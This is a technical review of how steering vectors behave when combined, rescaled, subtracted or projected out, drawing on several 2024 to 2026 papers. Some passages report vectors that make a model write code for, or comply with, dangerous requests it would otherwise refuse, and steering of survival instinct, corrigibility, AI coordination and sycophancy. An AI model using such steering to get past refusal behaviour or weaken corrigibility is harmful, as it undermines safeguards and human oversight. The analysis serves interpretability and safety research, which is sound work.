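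Many of the new vectors were about 20 long. When scaled down to a length of 7, those tested no longer produced code, and the model refused the dangerous test request as it normally would. Averages of the vectors also lost the effect:

| Code vectors averaged | Length of the mean, if each is 20 long | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Code |
| 2 | 14.1 | Code, a refusal, or a mixture |
| 3 | 11.5 | Compliance with the request, but in prose |
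| 20 | 4.5 | Refusal |

Averages of the code vectors produced code again once they were scaled back up to a length of 20. A reader had pointed out in the discussion that the averages were shorter and suggested lengthening them, which was done by multiplying the mean of n vectors by √n. Before that, the unscaled averages had looked like evidence that the code vectors don't combine.

Suppose the model wrote code whenever a single linear readout was high enough, and each of the 20 vectors raised that readout by 5, which was enough. Their mean would also raise it by 5, so it would produce code without being stretched. The unstretched mean did not produce code, so the response was not linear in this sense.

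Each vector also doesn't seem to need to pass a threshold individually. In the stretched mean of 20 vectors, each contributes a length of only 4.5, while a single vector was already too weak at a length of 7. The weak contributions must therefore add up. A threshold on the total length fits both results, and would also match the p = 2 curve that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found for random directions at the edge of a plateau.

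This evidence is informal and comes mostly from reading replies to one prompt. Stretching also worked less well for other behaviors. For example, stretched means of vectors for posing science problems sometimes made the model comply with dangerous requests instead. A threshold on total length helps here only because every vector leads to code. When the vectors are for different behaviors, a long enough sum may leave the plateau without containing enough of any one vector to produce its behavior.

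### How much steering can the text bear?

Keeping every vector at full strength avoids dilution but makes the total vector longer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) report results that show the effects of both problems. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis and archaic language, mostly from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit a user's taste. For each vector, they looked for the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

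They then combined pairs of vectors in four ways, one of them at two different layers. The scores below are averages over the two traits:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, traits | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, traits | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing the overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
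| Mean of equally long vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Mean of equally long vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Trait scores were 16 to 40 points lower than with single vectors. Using separate layers didn't avoid the loss, and it gave some of the least coherent text. The likely reason is that tuning had already set many vectors close to the strength at which text becomes incoherent, so adding a second vector at full strength exceeded that limit. The differences between the sum, separate layers and the tuned mean are hard to interpret because Subbiah and colleagues used separate layers for all three methods when two vectors had different best layers.

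Averaging equally long vectors kept the text coherent, but the means were probably too weak. Subbiah and colleagues multiplied each mean by twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. A vector of average length therefore had a strength of about 1 in a pair and 0.5 in a group of four, while the search for the best single-vector strengths started with values from 1 to 5. On the summaries and emails, adding more vectors with this method raised coherence and lowered trait scores, as one would expect from dilution. With four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the requested traits.

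Some of those low scores come from the individual vectors, not from combining them. Subbiah and colleagues made and tuned the vectors on short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", and many worked less well on summaries and emails even when used alone. The scores for pairs in the table avoid this problem because they come from the same kind of short question.

They suggest raising the strength as the number of vectors grows, but this can help only up to a point. Suppose each behavior needs a strength of t, each vector has length 1, and the text breaks down once the total vector is longer than L. The sum of n perpendicular vectors at strength t is t√n long, so all n behaviors can appear only if

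n ≤ (L/t)²

If t is 0.6 and L is 1, two behaviors can occur together but three cannot, whatever strengths the researcher chooses. Even if the readout for each behavior were linear, the sum of three vectors would fail to produce all three behaviors.

### Opposed and unequal vectors

Real steering vectors are often neither perpendicular nor equally long. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, and those for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46. In a separate set of personality traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer.

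If the concise and expert vectors both have length 1, their sum has a component of only 0.55 along each, because each cancels 0.45 of the other, so both tones should weaken. Doubling the strength would restore these components but also make the total vector longer.

Unequal lengths can make cancellation much worse. If two vectors have the same cosine of −0.45, but one is 2.8 long and the other is 1 long, their sum pushes 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35 along the longer vector and 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter one. The sum steers the model away from the weaker behavior, so a researcher would see the stronger behavior appear and the weaker one reverse. Something like this may have happened to anti-immigration in the merged vectors from van der Weij and colleagues, but they don't report the angles between their vectors.

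### Vectors that were unreliable alone

An average score can make a vector look more dependable than it is. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. For individual behaviors, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Each vector was an average of activation differences, and vectors worked best when those differences pointed in similar directions.

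Suppose two vectors each push the model toward their intended behavior on two-thirds of prompts, independently of each other. Both then do so on only 44% of prompts. With five such vectors, all five do so on only 13%. A sum would therefore often fail even if the vectors did not interact.

A vector that has little effect alone can also interfere with useful ones. When van der Weij and colleagues subtracted only the sycophancy vector at layer 15, it had almost no effect. Through a search, they chose a strength of 5 for it, compared with 0.5 to 2 for the other four vectors. If all five were about equally long, the sycophancy vector contributed more than half of the total strength in the weighted merges they subtracted. This may be why subtracting the weighted sum raised the myopia score above its unsteered level instead of lowering it.

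Weak single vectors may also explain the lowest published scores for summed vectors, which come from Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. Their own method trains a new input token for each behavior and another token, playing the role of "and", to join them. They used summed steering vectors as a baseline. The 15 behaviors were ones that a program can check, such as replying in Spanish, in capitals or in 10 to 50 words. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's replies that met every requirement:

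| Method | Pairs | Pairs with a new behavior | Triples | Triples with a new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |

A "new" behavior here is one that Radevski and colleagues left out when training the joining token, so the distinction doesn't matter for the steering vectors. The model could meet most of these requirements together, since it did so when given instructions. But Radevski and colleagues don't report how often each steering vector worked alone. If each succeeded in 12.6% of replies, independently of the other, a pair would succeed in 1.6%, which matches the score in the table. They also cite evidence from Stolfo and colleagues that steering vectors alone do much worse than instructions on requirements of this kind.

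Radevski and colleagues used layer 10 and a strength of 3 for every behavior, based on how single vectors performed on a small validation set. Spanish, capital letters and a word limit probably don't all work best at the same layer and strength. They describe the steered output as broken, and the few replies that met the requirements averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality. The summed vector was therefore probably too strong for the model to write coherent text, even if some of its components were too weak to produce their behaviors.

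### Were the strengths badly chosen?

One could reply that sums fail because researchers choose poor strengths or layers, and not because the model responds nonlinearly. Most of the failures are open to this objection, since few researchers tuned the combination itself:

| Study | Settings tuned for single vectors | Settings tuned for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Layer and strength for each vector | None for merged vectors |
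| Subbiah and colleagues | Layer and strength for each vector | None |
| Radevski and colleagues | One layer and strength for all vectors | None |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Strength for each trait | Strength for each combination |

Van der Weij and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have worked. They also added the five vectors at separate layers, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they had to single vectors, while agreeableness and anti-immigration remained weak and unstable. They conclude that using separate layers is more promising than merging the vectors. But they tried the separate-layer version at 81 overall strengths and each merged vector at only one, so the improvement may have come from the wider search.

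*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* also attributes its success to adding each vector at its own best layer and strength, but it doesn't compare this with adding both vectors at one layer.

The best evidence against the objection comes from Ghasemi and colleagues, who looked for the highest strength that kept the text coherent, separately for each combination of traits. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 10. The table shows how much summed vectors raised the average score above that of the unsteered model:

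| Model and type of trait | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tone | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, personality | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tone | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personality | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tone | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personality | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Coherence stayed between 84 and 89 out of 100, so the text hadn't broken down. If the only problem were a limit on the length of the summed vector, and gains were proportional to strength, equally long perpendicular vectors would keep 71% of their gain in pairs and 58% in triples. Most of the gains in the table fell further. The comparison is rough because the unsteered scores for tone were higher for pairs and triples than for single tones, which left less room for improvement.

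Some of the personality pairs, such as evil and empathy, are also hard to express in one reply. But this can't be the whole explanation for Qwen, because the method Ghasemi and colleagues propose raised the average score for pairs of personality traits by 1.78 in the same model. Their method rotates activations toward the traits instead of adding vectors. It also acts at every layer and only on tokens whose activations point away from a trait, so its advantage doesn't come from rotation alone.

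Even this tuning may have missed settings that work, since it appears to have adjusted only the overall strength of each combination, not the balance between its vectors. A full search is practical for two vectors, where trying ten strengths for each gives 100 settings, but five vectors would require 100,000.

Poor tuning therefore likely caused much of the failure in the studies by van der Weij, Subbiah and Radevski and their colleagues, but it probably doesn't explain all of the loss that Ghasemi and colleagues found. The rest doesn't have to come from an interaction inside the model, because opposed vectors cancel even when every readout is linear. None of these studies measured the interaction term. To separate the explanations, a researcher could try a grid of strengths for two vectors that work reliably alone, and record the replies and the logits for each behavior. If some setting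 produces both behaviors, the original strengths were wrong. If none does, and the effects on the logits still add, the likely causes are cancellation or a limit on total vector length. If the effects on the logits don't add, the model's response to one vector depends on the other.

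## Is subtracting a behavior the reverse of adding it?

A researcher can try to reduce a behavior by subtracting its vector, v. If the model responds linearly, a vector that raises a score by 10 points when added lowers it by 10 when subtracted. Testing this requires applying v and −v separately to the unsteered model, because adding v and then subtracting it at the same layer always restores the original activation.

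### A test with three runs

Let f be the measure of the output and h the activation. Run the model with v added, with v subtracted and with neither, and compute the second difference:

D = f(h+v) + f(h−v) − 2f(h)

D is zero for a linear effect. If adding v raises the score by 10 and subtracting it lowers the score by only 4, D is 6. D equals the interaction term for v and −v with its sign reversed, because adding both vectors leaves h unchanged. D therefore also measures curvature, as a weighted average of vᵀHv along the line from h−v to h+v.

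The effect can be nonlinear even when D is zero. If the probability starts at 50%, adding 2 to the logit raises it to 88% and subtracting 2 lowers it to 12%, so D is zero. But adding 4 raises it to only 98%, while a straight line through the other three points would give 126%.

The same three runs also separate the part of the effect that changes sign with v from the part that doesn't:

reversing part = [f(h+v) − f(h−v)] / 2

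non-reversing part = D / 2

In the example with changes of +10 and −4, the reversing part is 7 and the non-reversing part is 3. Damage to the text should fall mostly in the non-reversing part. In the simplified model from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, cross-entropy rises quadratically, so subtracting a weak vector does as much harm as adding it.

### Ceilings and floors

Some asymmetries appear only because the behavior is measured as a probability. If a behavior starts at a probability of 0.95, adding 2 to its logit raises the probability to 0.993, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 0.72. The fall is about five times as large as the rise, even though the logit changes by the same amount in both cases. If the behavior started at 0.05, the rise would be larger.

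*PERSONA* reports scores from 0 to 100 for its ten personality vectors at four strengths. The last column below gives the change in log-odds for each step in strength from −1 to 2, with each score treated as a probability.

| Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | D at strength 1 | Steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 | −40.8 | 3.01, 0.14, −0.29 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | −24.4 | 1.87, 0.03, −0.16 |
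| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | +2.0 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | +26.2 | 0.75, 1.72, 3.59 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | +78.9 | 1.41, 5.19, 1.59 |

A ceiling on scores could explain the calm row. Calmness started at 96.1, and no vector in this test scored above 97.7, which may be close to the practical maximum. The log-odds steps still look unequal, but they are calculated with a maximum of 100 and are unreliable this close to the top. A ceiling explains the dependable vector less well, since its score could have risen a few points but rose only 0.2.

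The scale's floor explains the self-interested row well. Subtracting the vector lowered the score by 2.9 points and adding it raised the score by 4.9, but the two steps are nearly equal in log-odds. A bounded scale can't explain the nervous row, where each step in log-odds is about twice the one before, or the jump for carelessness, which is also too large. Two other judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave similar scores for all these vectors, so these results are not caused by one judge's way of scoring.

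### Is "minus nervous" the same as "plus calm"?

*PERSONA* derives its vectors for opposite traits from different prompts and questions. The vectors point in strongly opposed directions but are not exact negatives of each other.

Subtracting the nervous vector lowered nervousness from 13.0 to 6.6, and adding the calm vector raised calmness from 96.1 to 96.6. Neither score had much room to move, so this comparison reveals little. Steering the other way leaves more room:

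| Pair of traits | Subtracting the vector for the first trait | Adding the vector for the second trait |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, nervous | Calm falls from 96.1 to 54.8 | Nervous rises from 13.0 to 45.6 |
| Dependable, careless | Dependable falls from 93.5 to 68.9 | Careless rises from 2.8 to 83.8 |
| Compassionate, self-interested | Compassionate falls from 90.8 to 71.8 | Self-interested rises from 7.7 to 12.6 |

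For calm and nervous, adding one trait and subtracting the other changed the scores by similar amounts. Adding carelessness changed the scores far more than subtracting dependability, while subtracting compassion changed them more than adding self-interest. These comparisons are rough because the two scores in each row come from different questions, and the vectors may differ in length. A proper test would score both traits under both interventions.

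Adding the outgoing vector while subtracting the solitary vector raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing vector alone. This would be expected if the negated solitary vector points partly in the outgoing direction, because subtracting the solitary vector would then mainly strengthen the steering in that direction.

### Subtraction needs something to remove

Panickssery and colleagues tested both signs on seven behaviors in Llama 2 13B Chat. The scores are average probabilities of the answer that matches the behavior, over 50 questions:

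| Behavior | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | +0.15 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | +0.14 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | +0.12 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | +0.21 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | −0.14 |

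In the first five rows, adding the vector changed the average at least twice as much as subtracting it. These averages start well away from 0 and 1, but individual questions can still be near a floor or ceiling. Suppose half the questions start at a logit of 5 and the other half at −1. Their average probability is 0.63. Adding 2 to every logit raises the average to 0.87, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 0.50. This asymmetry is about as large as the one in the corrigibility row, even though every logit moved equally in both directions.

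The results with system prompts also suggest that the asymmetry depends on the starting point and not only on the vector. The prompt for myopic answers raised the starting average. With that prompt, subtracting the vector lowered the score by 0.33, compared with 0.05 without it, and adding the vector raised the score by only 0.13. D changed from +0.12 to −0.20 for the same vector. For corrigibility, D also changed sign, from +0.14 to −0.11.

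Logits or log-odds for each question would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the scale. The best evidence that subtraction can truly reverse addition comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who found that log-odds changed linearly whether the vector was added or subtracted.

Sycophancy doesn't follow this pattern, because adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score. The reversing part is only 0.02 and the non-reversing part is −0.05, so most of the change didn't depend on whether the vector was added or subtracted. Yet on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the replies, adding the same kind of vector increased sycophancy and subtracting it reduced it. For example, when asked about eating only dessert, the smaller 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

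A vector's sign can be misleading, because adding a vector v sometimes suppresses the concept it detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports this for directions along which text with the concept has higher readings than text without it. When only a small amount of v is added, the effect depends on the slope of the output f along v, ∇f·v, which can be negative even when v detects the concept well.

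### Absence is not an opposite direction

Unlike heat, most topics and many behaviors have no opposite. Text that is not about weddings can be about anything else, so there is no single direction for "not weddings". A difference-of-means vector still has a negative, which points toward whatever texts the researcher chose for comparison.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the comparison texts used to build a steering vector. A contrastive set expresses the opposite concept, such as gloomy text for joy, while a random set lacks the concept. In their simplified model, subtracting a large multiple of the vector concentrates probability on the tokens that are least likely in the target texts relative to the comparison texts. Subtraction therefore makes particular words more likely, even when the researcher only wanted fewer joyful ones.

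*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a problem with subtraction in a model that computes each concept's contribution to every token's logit. Suppose the concept of publishing contributes 3 to the logit of "editor" and −2 to that of "goat". Subtracting these contributions lowers "editor" by 3, as intended, but also raises "goat" by 2. With strong suppression, such unrelated words can dominate the text. The paper's remedy is to subtract only the positive contributions, which lowers "editor" and leaves "goat" unchanged. This remedy is nonlinear, so subtracting a concept is no longer the reverse of adding it.

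*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence. They ran texts with and without a property through a sparse autoencoder and took the difference in each feature's average activation. They built a steering vector meant to raise the features with the largest positive differences and lower those with the largest negative ones. On Gemma-2-2B, including the negative features often made the results worse, especially when there were few positive features. They left the negative features out of their main experiments.

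Their explanation is that the positive features have related meanings, while the negative ones are mostly unrelated. For praise, the positive features included encouragement, good wishes and admiration. The negative features included criticism, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Lowering all of these could easily remove something that ordinary sentences need. The choice of comparison texts also mattered. In the conspiracy task, one of the texts without the property mentioned rain in the forecast, and weather descriptions appeared among the negative features.

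This explanation is plausible, but the published comparison covers only two tasks, anger and praise, with ten samples per combination of settings. It also involves lowering some features while trying to produce a behavior, which is not quite the same as subtracting a behavior's whole vector.

A steering vector can have negative components along features that are more active on prompts without a behavior than on prompts with it, so subtracting the vector strengthens those features. For example, subtracting a conspiracy vector might make a model talk more about the weather. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) looks for such features using the behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues tested.

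### Leaving the range of natural activations

Even a well-estimated vector may work in only one direction. Let m₀ be the average activation without a property and m₁ the average with it, so v = m₁ − m₀. Adding v to an activation near m₀ moves it near m₁, where ordinary text produces many activations. Subtracting v moves it near 2m₀ − m₁, which is equally far from m₀ in the opposite direction. If the property is either present or absent, ordinary text may never produce activations there.

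Suppose French text has a value of 1 along the French direction and English text has a value of 0. Subtracting the French vector from English text gives −1, which corresponds to no language. Subtracting it from French text gives 0, a normal value. This would make subtraction more predictable when the behavior is present, as it was after the prompt for myopic answers. But a floor effect could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would use prompts where the property is absent and measure whether −v damages ordinary text more than v does at equal strength. Weak vectors should do equal damage at both signs, so the difference would appear only at higher strengths.

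### Do side effects reverse too?

If a steering vector changes an unrelated ability, the sign of that change can help identify its cause. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of controlling Gemma 2 models and found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept. When they reversed the steering direction in Gemma-2-2B-it, some of the gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, disappeared or became losses.

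If adding a vector produces a gain and subtracting it produces an equal loss, the whole effect reverses with the sign. If subtracting it produces no change, the effect has two equal parts, one that reverses and one that doesn't, and they cancel when the vector is subtracted. Yang and colleagues conclude that the injected concept interacts with the tested ability. Soo and colleagues had seen a similar small gain on MMLU-Pro and suggested that weak steering might act as helpful noise. But random noise would have the same average effect whether added or subtracted, so the reversal is evidence against that idea, at least for the interventions where it occurred.

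These gains are consistent with the prediction about cross-entropy, which assumes a model already at the minimum of its training loss. A model is not at its best possible score on MMLU, so steering it slightly in one direction can raise the score and steering it in the other can lower it.

Side effects on safety can reverse as well. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that when adding a vector made a model easier to attack, subtracting it made the model harder to attack by a roughly similar amount, and vice versa. *PERSONA* offers a looser comparison because it adds vectors for opposite traits rather than subtracting one. Without steering, 25.3% of harmful requests succeeded. The inventive vector raised this rate by 4.5 points and the consistent vector lowered it by 4.8. But the nervous vector lowered it by 4.2 points, and the calm vector barely changed it. A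 ceiling on the judge's calmness scores can't explain the calm vector's small effect, since the success rate could still rise or fall. Perhaps the model was already calm.

### Does training resist one direction?

*PERSONA* attributes the small effect of the self-interested vector to safety training, which supposedly makes antisocial traits harder to induce. The main evidence is that adding this vector raised the self-interest score by only 4.9 points, while adding the careless vector raised the carelessness score by 81.0.

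However, resistance in one direction should make the rise smaller than the fall, but in log-odds the rise was slightly larger. The vector seems to be weak in both directions. Subtracting the compassionate vector also lowered compassion by 19 points, so training did not block every move away from kindness. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, the same method produced a score of 4.75 out of 5 for "antagonistic", that test's term for low agreeableness. The test used a different model, judge and scale, so it shows only that safety training doesn't always prevent such a trait.

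Panickssery and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a general resistance from safety training. Llama 2 Chat had safety training, but adding the survival-instinct vector moved the score four times as much as subtracting it. Resistance could still matter for particular traits. A researcher could test this by adding and subtracting the same vector in a model before and after safety training, and checking whether the effects become less symmetric on a logit scale.

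### Why removing a direction is not subtraction

Subtraction often reduces a behavior without eliminating it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives at every step of a reasoning model's output, and the average number of such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) took vectors trained to produce concepts and applied them with negative strengths. This suppressed the concepts without further training, but instructing the model to avoid a concept worked better overall.

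A fixed subtraction takes away the same amount from every activation, however much of the property is there. Projection instead removes exactly the component that each activation has along a direction. With v̂ as the vector scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

h − (h·v̂)v̂

Suppose v̂ is (1, 0), and compare this with subtracting the fixed vector (2, 0):

| Activation | Subtract once | Subtract twice | Project once | Project twice |
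|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | (−4, 1) | (−6, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Projecting a second time has no effect, because the component is already zero. In the last row, projection moves the activation in the opposite direction from subtraction. Adding a fixed vector can't undo projection, because all three activations end up at the same point and their starting points are lost.

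Projecting out two directions can give different results depending on the order, unlike adding two steering vectors. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and the activation (2, 0). Removing (1, 0) first gives (0, 0), and removing the other direction then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the activation becomes (1, −1) and then (0, −1), which again has a component along (0.71, 0.71). The order doesn't matter if the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to remove both has to project out the whole plane they span.

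Zero may also be the wrong target for the component along v̂. If that component averages 5 in ordinary text and 8 in nervous text, subtracting 3 brings a typical nervous activation to the ordinary level, while projection reduces it to 0. Setting the component to 5 avoids this, and the size of the change still depends on the activation, much like the variable strength that Stolfo and colleagues used for format instructions. With any of these methods, later layers can add the component back, so removing it throughout the model requires repeating the operation after each layer's updates.
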